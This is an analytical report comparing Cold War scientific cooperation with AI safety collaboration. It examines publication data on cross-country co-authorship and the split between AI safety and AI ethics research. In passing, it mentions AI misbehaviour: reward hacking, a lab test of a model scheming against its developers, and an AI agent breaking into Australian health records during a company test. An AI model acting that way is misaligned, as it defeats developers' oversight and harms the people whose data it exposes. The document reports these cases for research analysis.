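The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 exposed both sides far more. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion. In 1987 they sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to settle the dispute by experiment.

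The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. American and Soviet teams measured both on site, each with its own equipment, to compare methods. The US wanted the Soviet Union to accept a method called CORRTEX, which measures the size of an explosion by how fast its shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby.

On the day of the second test, the White House said in a statement that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The US was still negotiating, so the statement was partly advocacy. Better evidence is that the two sides then agreed on procedures for checking compliance with the treaty, which came into force in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* presents this as a direct result of the experiment. The steps from the joint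 work to the treaty are few and on the public record, which makes this a much stronger case than Pugwash.

Both governments ordered the experiment during the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, so this was not a case of scientists bringing hostile governments together. The joint work removed a technical obstacle for leaders who already wanted a deal. If they hadn't wanted one, they could probably have found another objection.

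Some participants thought the human contact mattered more than the measurements. Scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories had never worked together before. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists.

### Laboratories after the Cold War

That contact became useful when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and both governments feared that somebody might steal plutonium or enriched uranium from poorly guarded Russian sites. During the 1990s, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together to guard and track this material, and studied ways to confirm that a warhead had been dismantled. They agreed on security rules in advance and shared procedures and general techniques, but not weapon designs. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of one of the Russian laboratories, described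 the 1988 experiment as key to all the later collaborations.

Russia in the 1990s was a weaker and friendlier partner than the Soviet Union had been, and the US paid for much of the work. A parallel exchange between American and Chinese laboratories may be closer to the situation in AI. It ran from 1994 to 1999, when a committee of the US Congress publicly accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. Personal trust between the scientists did not protect the exchange from the political scandal in the US.

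### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention is the cautionary example among the precedents. *What is Pugwash?*, from ISYP, the Pugwash movement's branch for students and young professionals, lists it among the treaties that early Pugwash work helped to shape. The US and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, promising to give up biological weapons. But the convention had no system of inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

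The Soviet government went on to expand a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union fell, he led a team that traced the deaths to the facility. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the illegal programme in 1992.

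So for about two decades, neither the signature nor the friendly contacts between biologists revealed the programme. Inspections might have missed it too, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons. But inspectors would at least have made the programme harder to hide, and a refusal to admit them would have raised suspicion.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

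Nuclear cooperation had several advantages that cooperation on AI safety lacks. One was that a few state laboratories held nearly all the expertise, so once Washington and Moscow had agreed on a joint experiment, they could tell their own scientists to carry it out. But private companies build most frontier AI models, so a government would have to persuade or compel them to take part.

Missiles and test sites are also easier to count than software, which anyone with access can copy in minutes. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that governments may badly misjudge a rival's progress in AI, and cites the shock over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap models as an example. Washington could detect a secret Soviet nuclear explosion much more easily. Large data centres are a partial exception, so many proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on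 computing hardware.

In 1988, American and Soviet physicists who disagreed about a measurement method could settle the question by detonating a nuclear bomb and comparing results in kilotons. AI safety has no comparable unit. AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. The joint experiment took place fourteen years after the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was signed, and verifying compliance was still useful. After fourteen years, a joint test of an AI model would be of only historical interest.

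In most of these respects AI looks more like biology than like nuclear weapons, which is discouraging given what happened to the biological weapons ban. But AI researchers have one advantage, which is that American and Chinese scientists already write papers together. The American and Soviet weapons laboratories had no such contact until the Cold War was nearly over.

People who defend the comparison usually base their case more on the rivals' motives than on the technology. Allison argues that even bitter rivals share some interests, and that one the superpowers shared was stopping other countries from getting the bomb. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, gives a detailed example. Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments reached an understanding that kept nuclear weapons out of West German control, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation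 Treaty of 1968. CNA chose cases from the early Cold War because officials were still learning to cooperate by trial and error, as they are with AI today. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and draws on the arms limitation talks of the 1970s to recommend shared technical standards and outside audits of AI systems.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw gloomier lessons from the same period. They studied the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. They conclude that cooperation may be risky, that technical experts need political skill to be useful, and that policymaking may look more like "muddling through" than grand strategy. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* complains that few commentators who compare AI talks to nuclear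 negotiations seem to have read much of the history.

The Cold War comparison is most convincing as evidence that rivals can help each other with safety, as they did when an accident on one side threatened the other. It is much less useful as a guide to how they might do so now, because the methods that worked depended on state control and on physical things that each side could measure.

### A few famous cases

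Advocates also tend to choose precedents because they turned out well. A doctoral researcher who commented on Rani's study raised this problem, which social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable. If one dialogue in twenty leads to a treaty and the other nineteen are forgotten, studying only the one that succeeded will make dialogue look far more effective than it is.

Rani replied that she wanted to know how much good the best dialogues can do, rather than the effect of a typical one, because a few big successes may account for most of the benefit. That is a reasonable aim for someone deciding whether to fund many cheap conferences, most of which can fail. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether to let a rival's scientists into a particular laboratory, where failures matter as much as successes because a single leak could do serious damage. The same commenter suggested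 listing all major track-II dialogues, which would be a start towards finding out how often they achieve anything.

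## Publication records across countries

Databases of research papers avoid one weakness of the Cold War cases, because they list ordinary joint work alongside the famous examples. They also usually record where each author works, so anyone can count how often researchers in different countries write together. The results depend heavily on what counts as a safety paper and on how one counts a paper with authors in three countries.

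### Which countries write the papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, publishes one of the broadest counts. ETO trained a machine-learning model to find papers on AI safety, loosely defined, in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. The table gives figures from ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024. A paper counts for every country where one of its authors works, and "highly cited" means roughly the top tenth of each year's papers by citations.

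| Country | Papers | Share of all papers | Share of highly cited papers | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 1,481% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% | 137% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 4% | 177% |

All of these shares are probably too low, because some papers have no information on where their authors work. These papers count toward the world total but not toward any country's.

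The previous edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023 and gave the US 30% of papers and China 12%. The American share is lower in the newer edition, probably mostly because the data or the model changed. Thirty percent of the previous edition's 45,000 papers is about 13,500, which is more American papers than the newer edition counts for a slightly later period, even though the field was growing. Growth rates within a single edition are safer to use, and they show Chinese output rising much faster than American output from a lower base.

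A narrower definition of safety research gives a much smaller count. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts only Chinese technical papers on the safety of frontier AI. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 a month. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the 2026 edition in July. That edition found 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). ETO's total for China averages about 94 papers a month over six years, so most of what ETO calls safety research would not meet Concordia's definition.

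### How often authors work across borders

Most AI papers come from a single country. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports that the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University counted 118,000 papers from early 2025 to early 2026. About 60% had authors at more than one institution, and the figure for international collaboration was 29.9%. International papers were therefore about 30% of the total if that figure is a share of all papers, or about 18% if it is a share of those with several institutions.

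Bucknall and colleagues tracked how often American authors wrote AI safety papers with colleagues in each foreign country. China overtook Britain as their most frequent foreign partner in 2017 and has stayed ahead since. But a large majority of the American papers had no foreign co-author. AI research in general is also mostly domestic, and a large country offers plenty of partners at home, so this doesn't show that safety researchers are unusually reluctant to work with foreigners.

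The chart's percentages need careful reading because a paper with authors in the US, China and Britain appears twice, once for each foreign country. Suppose American researchers write ten safety papers. Six have only American authors, two also have Chinese authors, one also has British authors, and one has both Chinese and British authors. There are at least three ways to turn these counts into percentages.

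| Way of counting | China | Britain | No foreign co-author | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country once per paper, out of 10 papers | 30% | 20% | 60% | 110% |
| Each country once per paper, out of 11 entries | 27% | 18% | 55% | 100% |
| Three-country paper split in half | 25% | 15% | 60% | 100% |

Adding China's 30% to Britain's 20% in the first row gives 50% international papers, but the true figure is 40%. The second row adds up to 100% but makes the all-American papers look rarer than they are. China comes first in every row, so double counting is unlikely to explain a clear lead. It could change the order of two nearly level countries if researchers in one of them mostly join large multinational papers.

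A bigger problem is that the chart stops at 2022, and the field has changed a lot since then. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 onwards. It found 2,328 safety papers, only 114 of them from 2022 or earlier. By that measure, about 95% of the field's conference papers are too recent for the chart.

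### American and Chinese co-authors

Whether American and Chinese researchers are drifting apart depends partly on whether one counts their joint papers or compares that count with the two countries' total output. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* divides the number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' totals (the square root of their product). If joint papers rise from 100 to 150 while each country's total rises from 1,000 to 3,000, this ratio falls from 10% to 5%, even though researchers are writing more joint papers than before.

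Joint American and Chinese AI papers held up better at first than the two countries' joint work in other fields. ETO found that they rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021, while a Japanese government analysis found that joint papers in all subjects fell by 5% in 2021. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight counted 141 papers with both American and Chinese institutions at the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, one of the three leading AI conferences, up from 134 the year before. The conference grew faster, so their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

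Studies covering longer periods do find a decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025 and describe a peak in international collaboration between 2017 and 2021, followed by a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. According to The Wire China, the study found that US-China collaboration on AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has fallen in recent years. This doesn't necessarily contradict the small rise ETO found in 2021, since the share can fall while the number of joint papers grows, and the two counts use different databases.

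In ASPI's data on 74 technologies, nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016, but the proportion has since fallen to slightly more than one in four. ASPI links the fall to US security policies, and the timing fits. But the pandemic stopped most travel between the two countries in 2020, and Chinese researchers were also finding new partners in countries such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, so it is unclear from the timing alone how much the policies mattered.

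The amount of research countries produce also affects how close they appear. China was the strongest AI research partner of the US, Britain and the European Union in data from the research company Digital Science (Ellis, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, 2025). That is partly because China produces so much AI research. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel tried to allow for this in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), using about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. They built random networks in which each country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total number of joint papers. They then calculated how many standard deviations the actual number of joint papers between two countries was from the random average. If the random networks averaged 100 joint papers with a standard deviation of 10, an actual count of 80 would score −2.

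The US and China wrote fewer papers together than the random-network benchmark predicted, and the gap grew between 2000 and 2021 even though the number of joint papers rose. The finding held when Gallo and colleagues built the random networks in two other ways. They conclude that the two countries are holding back, which goes further than the evidence. The benchmark doesn't account for distance, language or research interests, any of which could keep the number of joint papers low without anyone choosing to hold back. A change in research interests might also explain why the gap grew, though distance can't.

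Britain and Germany grew closer to the US and further from China, while India, Singapore and South Korea did the opposite. France, Italy, Canada and Japan grew closer to both. Gallo and colleagues see this last group as potential bridges, but a French team that writes with Americans on one project and with Chinese researchers on another does not necessarily bring the two groups together.

All this concerns AI research in general. The evidence on safety research shows that China is America's main foreign partner, but not whether their collaboration has followed the wider decline since 2019. It may have declined less, because governments have repeatedly endorsed cooperation on safety, or more, because some safety work needs access to frontier models that companies and governments guard closely.

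Fewer joint papers could mean worse research. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* finds that the two countries' joint papers have more impact than the work they do separately. Some of this difference may be due to selection, because strong researchers attract foreign partners more easily.

### Where the people, money and computing power are

Seven of the ten organisations with the most safety papers in ETO's data are American, two are Chinese and one is German. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 papers, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Tsinghua has the most highly cited papers, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126.

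Specialist safety groups are concentrated in fewer places. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched its conference papers for organisations and funders known for safety work. The three organisations that led the most papers were MATS, a fellowship programme based in Berkeley, California (48), Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind, headquartered in London (42). Britain's position may be getting stronger, since Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes the country as gaining influence through its growing safety community. The American funder Open Philanthropy was thanked in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder in ten.

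This dominance is weaker than it looks. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the project could check had a link to any of these organisations, so most of the recent growth has come from elsewhere. The search also covered only organisations its compilers had listed, so it would have missed a small group in Lagos or Jakarta that they hadn't heard of.

Money is a problem even in China, which has the second-largest output. EconoTimes reports that 20 of the 28 key Chinese groups in Concordia AI's 2026 report are at universities. Nick Corvino, a writer for ChinaTalk, says independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign charities can't easily fund them, because Chinese law requires the charities to register an office or work through a Chinese partner whose bank account receives the funds. But no figures are available on how much money independent groups get.

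The ability to build advanced models is even more concentrated than safety publishing. The US and China build most of the notable AI models but account for at most a third of the safety papers in ETO's data. Missing affiliations explain part of this difference. Another likely reason is that writing a safety paper can take far less computing power than building a leading model.

Researchers in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia can test a model that the public can use, or examine one whose weights anyone can download. But they usually can't study an unreleased model, or repeat a large training run to see what made it unsafe, without a partner who has the computing power. That partner then has considerable influence over what they study.

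No African or Latin American country is in ETO's top ten for number of safety papers or for number of highly cited ones. India's output has grown faster than any other large producer's. Its papers average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American papers, partly because newer papers have had less time to be cited. Singapore isn't in the top ten for number of papers but accounts for 3% of the highly cited ones.

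*Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, which falls under AI ethics, finds a similar pattern. American authors appear on 389 papers, British authors on 79 and Chinese authors on 60. India has the most of any country in the underrepresented regions, with 25. These regions are also largely missing from the network of joint papers, which matters because bias depends heavily on local language and society. In AI research generally, though, researchers in non-Western countries have joined more cross-border projects over the past ten years, according to a Rest of World analysis that OODA Loop's *Despite tensions, U.S.-China AI research collaborations are alive and well* summarises.

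Several programmes try to build research communities in Africa and Latin America. The Deep Learning Indaba, which first met in 2017, brings African machine-learning researchers together, and Khipu does the same in Latin America. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers specifically to work on risks from AI.

The results are easiest to see where a group has produced something others can use. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, created translation benchmarks for more than 30 of them. People with the same skills could help find out how a model's safeguards fail in those languages, though translation itself isn't safety research. It is harder to tell whether a training programme leaves a lasting research group behind. A fair test would compare people who won a place with applicants who narrowly missed one, checking several years later who was still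 doing research and where.

### Work that leaves no joint paper

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* acknowledges that workshop papers, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), reports and blog posts are a large part of the field. Conference records omit these, along with the work that companies keep private. These gaps could affect some countries more than others. ETO, for instance, leaves out articles that appear only in Chinese, so it misses some purely Chinese work and may make Chinese researchers look more international than they are.

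Databases also record where authors work, not where they come from. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* points out that American institutions rely heavily on Chinese talent. If a Chinese researcher at Stanford writes a paper with an American colleague there, the paper counts as American. If she moves back to Beijing and they keep working together, their next paper counts as international, although the collaboration hasn't changed.

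Researchers can also use each other's work without meeting. Knight found that 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS in 2025 featured Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta. Co-authorship figures don't count this kind of exchange. But downloading a model takes much less effort than designing an experiment together, and it requires no trust between the researchers.

Publication records don't show why two people did not write a paper together, and this is their most important omission. The two may never have met, may have had no money for the project, or may have feared the consequences. One American professor whose research is public told The Wire China that he was still very careful about his dealings with colleagues in China because he feared unwanted scrutiny. A publication database cannot distinguish a project he turned down for that reason from one that nobody proposed.

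## Publication records across disciplines

Publication records can also show how often researchers in different fields write together, and two recent studies use them to compare AI safety with AI ethics. Both fields try to prevent AI from doing harm, but they have different origins and mostly publish in different places. A split between them affects international work because governments and international bodies take advice from both. Roytburg and Miller complain that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics leaves out long-term catastrophic risks.

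### How the fields grew apart

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a future AI far more intelligent than people could escape human control, with catastrophic results. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into five engineering problems, including how to prevent reward hacking and how to supervise a system whose work people struggle to check. The field has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and gives high priority to preventing human extinction.

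AI ethics developed around systems already in use, such as facial recognition and software that ranks job applicants. Its researchers borrowed from moral philosophy, critical theory (which studies how power works in society) and the social study of science and technology. Its two main conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), started in 2018.

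The fields also rely on different evidence. Safety researchers attack models, score them on standard tests or try to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended. Many of the harms they study have not happened yet, so they have to rely on experiments instead of real cases. Ethics researchers audit systems in use, document whom those systems have harmed and involve affected people in their design. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that such participatory methods are almost entirely absent from safety research. Ethics researchers may see a laboratory test in which a model schemes against its developers as speculation, while safety researchers may think an audit of an old hiring tool reveals little about the next frontier model.

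### Distraction and vagueness

Many ethics researchers argue that focusing on distant risks distracts from present harms. In their view, talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes towards preventing an unlikely catastrophe cannot be used to help people AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups.

The strength of this argument depends on whether safety and ethics compete for the same resources. They may not compete for money, since a donor who stopped funding safety research might fund malaria prevention instead of fairness audits. Safety research has not crowded ethics out of conferences either. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 purely safety papers and 2,959 purely ethics papers, although the conferences they sampled included AIES and FAccT, which focus on ethics. Political attention is probably scarcer. For example, when Bengio and colleagues narrowed the *International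 AI Safety Report* to frontier risks, they dropped bias and privacy.

The argument also depends on a catastrophe being unlikely. Some ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection argue that fears of losing control are based on abilities that real systems often lack. This claim was easier to believe in 2022, before an AI agent broke into Australian health care records during a company's internal test.

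Safety researchers also complain that ethics proposals are too vague to implement. Someone training a model can measure how often it refuses a dangerous request, but an instruction to make the model "just" or "inclusive" doesn't specify what to change. This criticism is fair for some ethics writing but doesn't describe the field well. Ethics researchers have produced statistical measures of fairness, methods for auditing bias, and standard forms for describing a model or dataset and its limits. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted each field's proposed remedies into detailed types, they found 79 types for ethics and 70 for safety.

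Some ethics proposals aren't meant for engineers. A right to appeal an automated decision needs a law and someone to hear the appeals, and no change to the model would replace them. Safety researchers also have vague goals. Aligning an AI with "human values" leaves open whose values count, a question ethics researchers study.

### Counting links between the fields

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the search had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they had a language model remove papers that were mainly about something else. The model agreed with human checkers on more than 90% of a sample. After this filtering, 6,442 papers remained.

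Each paper's score is the share of its matching terms that come from the safety list. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. An author's score combines the scores of their papers. The lists, which Roytburg and Miller printed in the December 2025 version, are a little loose. "AI transparency" is a safety term while "transparency" is an ethics term, and the safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation". A paper on testing hiring tools for bias could come out as mixed even if it had little to do with AI safety.

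The main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join people of the same group. In an example with six researchers, A, B and C work on safety and have all written with one another, which makes three links. D, E and F work on ethics, and E has written with both D and F, which makes two more. C and D have also written together, so five of the six links join people of the same group.

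Five of the six links stay within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. Four links involve a safety researcher and three of those stay within safety, so that field's figure is 75%. For ethics, it is two out of three, or 67%. The overall figure is higher than either field's own because the link between C and D counts against both fields but only once in the total.

The real network has nearly the same proportions. Roytburg and Miller report 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. They also built a network of papers, in which two papers are linked if they share an author, and found homophily of 71.2%. Removing the 200 best-connected authors raised homophily among the remaining authors to 89.7%, and removing the next 200 raised it to 90.7%.

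### Where the mixed authors went

The author network covers only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, and 2,328 of them (51%) are mixed. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they count these mixed authors, although it makes a great difference. If C and D's joint paper used terms from both lists, both would become mixed authors, and the same six people could produce three different results depending on how mixed authors are counted.

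| Treatment of C and D | Links counted | Links within a field | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them as a third group that belongs to neither field | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Put each in the field they lean towards | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Leave them out | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The published 83.1% can't have been calculated by leaving out mixed authors, because that would always give 100%. A joint paper counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it, so a paper by someone with only pure safety papers and someone with only pure ethics papers would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics, which is impossible.

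It can't come from keeping mixed authors as a third group either, because the published figures are consistent only with two groups. If 73.5% of safety's links are internal, there are about 2.77 links within safety for every link between the fields. The 68.2% figure for ethics gives about 2.14. Together, 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, are within a field. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned each mixed author to one of the two fields, unless they departed from their own definitions.

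The paper describes the 83.1% as collaboration between authors who focus exclusively on one field, but about half the people in the network don't. The figure supports a much weaker claim, that most links join people who lean toward the same field.

Some of that similarity would appear even if researchers ignored fields when choosing partners, because the paper that links two authors moves both their scores in the same direction. If everyone wrote three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and belonged to the field of the majority, two people who shared one paper would land in the same field 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two people who shared none. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels and by rewiring the links at random. Both procedures break the connection between a paper and its authors' labels, so neither corrects for this effect.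 The size of the effect depends on how many papers people write, so 62.5% is not a baseline for the real network. But researchers' preference for their own field is probably weaker than the comparison with chance suggests.

### A few people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers.

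Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels, so the top 1% of authors connect the network as a whole and have no special role in linking the two fields. They also found that the share of routes through the top 1% falls to zero after they remove 100 authors. This is bound to happen, because the top 1% is only about 46 people.

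AI safety research also depends on a few people. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, maps 200 prominent safety papers and their 1,815 authors. Fewer than 10% of these authors have more than one affiliation, but this group makes up over 60% of the quarter who do most to connect the others. The selection is small and follows safety researchers' own reading lists, so it may exaggerate the role of famous people.

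The number of steps between authors is a more direct sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field are connected, against 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. However, the appendix to the 2025 version gives 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. At that distance, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, so ethics looks more like a scattered field next to a denser one than a closed camp.

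### Papers that ignore the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's fields. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from AIES and FAccT, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They then used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it takes up the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines ideas from both). Scores of 3 and 4 count as high.

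| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total, excluding 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. A low score isn't evidence of refusal, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and many have no reason to. For example, a researcher who invents a way to detect backdoors in a model can leave out fairness research without refusing to engage with it.

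Looking only at papers that mention the other field is more informative. About 85% of these still count as disengaged, usually because the mention is brief. Of the ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5% confront it, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that mention ethics. Bridging is about equally common, at 4.8% for ethics and 5.4% for safety. Even these figures are hard to judge without a comparison, such as how often robotics papers discuss computer vision researchers' arguments.

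The method probably misses some bridges between safety and ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place to find them. They also drew ethics papers only from the two specialist conferences, so they missed fairness papers at the general machine-learning conferences where safety researchers also publish.

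The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers by hand. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Only 100 of the papers they scored came from the disengaged group. If the model misplaced 2% of that group, about 67 papers would belong elsewhere, which is more than the total number of bridging papers.

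Open hostility seems rare in research papers, with 32 cases out of more than 3,500. The quarrel is easier to find elsewhere. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) mentions social media, conferences, preprints and public wagers between opposing researchers, and treats money and competition as only part of the cause. Neither large study covers social media or online forums, and interviews are a better way to learn why researchers keep apart. Both studies also sort papers by field, not country, so they can't show whether field, distance or money keeps a fairness researcher in Brazil from working with a safety researcher in California.

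### Problems that both fields work on

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose. They found many problems that both fields study from different angles.

| Problem | Typical ethics question | Typical safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Can people understand and challenge a decision about them? | Can developers monitor and control what happens inside the model? |
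| Unreliable tests | Do the tests capture fair outcomes? | Do the tests reveal misuse, weak performance or dangerous abilities? |
| Conditions that differ from training | Does the system become unfair to some groups? | Does the system stop working properly? |
| Undisclosed training data | Where did the data come from, and is it legal to use? | What has the model memorised, and how does the data affect its abilities? |
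| Learning human values | Whose values should a system follow? | How can a system learn values and act on them? |
| Models that anyone can download | Who controls AI, and who can afford it? | Who might misuse the model? |

One author assigned these categories from titles and abstracts, and nobody else checked them. The general pattern is still plausible, since several of the topics would be hard for either field to fully address alone.

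The fields overlap most directly on human values. About a third of the bridging and confronting papers deal with moral reasoning in AI, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Some bridging papers use a safety technique, such as training a model to follow written principles, to answer an ethical question about which principles to choose. Confronting papers often dispute that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

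The fields have much less contact over technical robustness, a system's ability to withstand attacks and unusual inputs. A fifth of the disengaged papers address it, but none of the 59 bridging papers do. This gap matters because one field's safeguard can interfere with the other's. Researchers have found that some methods for reducing toxic speech make a language model biased against marginalised groups. Others have proved that making a system's learning both private and resistant to attack is harder than achieving either alone. Only six papers that engage with both fields consider what happens when many AI systems interact, although systems that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

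### Where each field publishes

An outsider can start reading about AI ethics with the proceedings of AIES and FAccT, which are peer-reviewed. AI safety has no equivalent conference, and its researchers often release new work as preprints or blog posts. One important outlet is the Alignment Forum, a website launched in 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders thought that an online forum could review ideas faster and more thoroughly than a journal or conference.

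Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Posting it online is faster than publishing it in a traditional journal, but *An alignment journal features and policies*, by the founders of a new journal in the field, argues that online feedback is very uneven and that only the most popular posts get deep expert review. It also argues that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the subject, that machine-learning conferences favour short-term performance gains, and that workshops are expensive to attend and do little for a researcher's career.

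These habits make safety work harder for outsiders to find and evaluate. An ethics researcher who searches a database of published papers may never find the best reply to her argument if it appeared as a blog post. If she does find it, she can't easily tell whether an expert has checked it. A university that counts only peer-reviewed papers also gives its staff little reason to join forum discussions.

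The new journal is meant to fix this. It plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to publish a reviewer's guide to each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. When MacKinlay and Riedel's *An alignment journal coming soon* announced the project, a reader objected that phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" assumed the outlook of the online alignment community. The organisers replied that this was just how they talked and promised more conventional wording.

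The journal may make safety research easier to find without bringing the two fields much closer. It will begin with mainly theoretical work. The organisers warned in one reply that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing work from fields with less objective standards. Peer-reviewed safety research is also becoming more common elsewhere. For instance, the proceedings of AAAI (2026), a large AI conference, include a special track on alignment.

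### Shared problems, venues and money

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to work on specific problems together without first settling their philosophical differences. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared test in which a model must resist attempts to get around its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. This would catch a developer who improved one by worsening the other, and researchers could contribute without changing their views about extinction. But the fields already share many problems and still seldom engage with each other's arguments, so somebody has to design a project that needs both kinds of expertise.

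Shared venues could help such people meet. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was founded in 2024 for researchers in both fields. Its second conference, in Paris in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. The proceedings IASEAI published that July include a test of whether frontier models can act stealthily, a method for detecting bias, and Roytburg and Miller's study.

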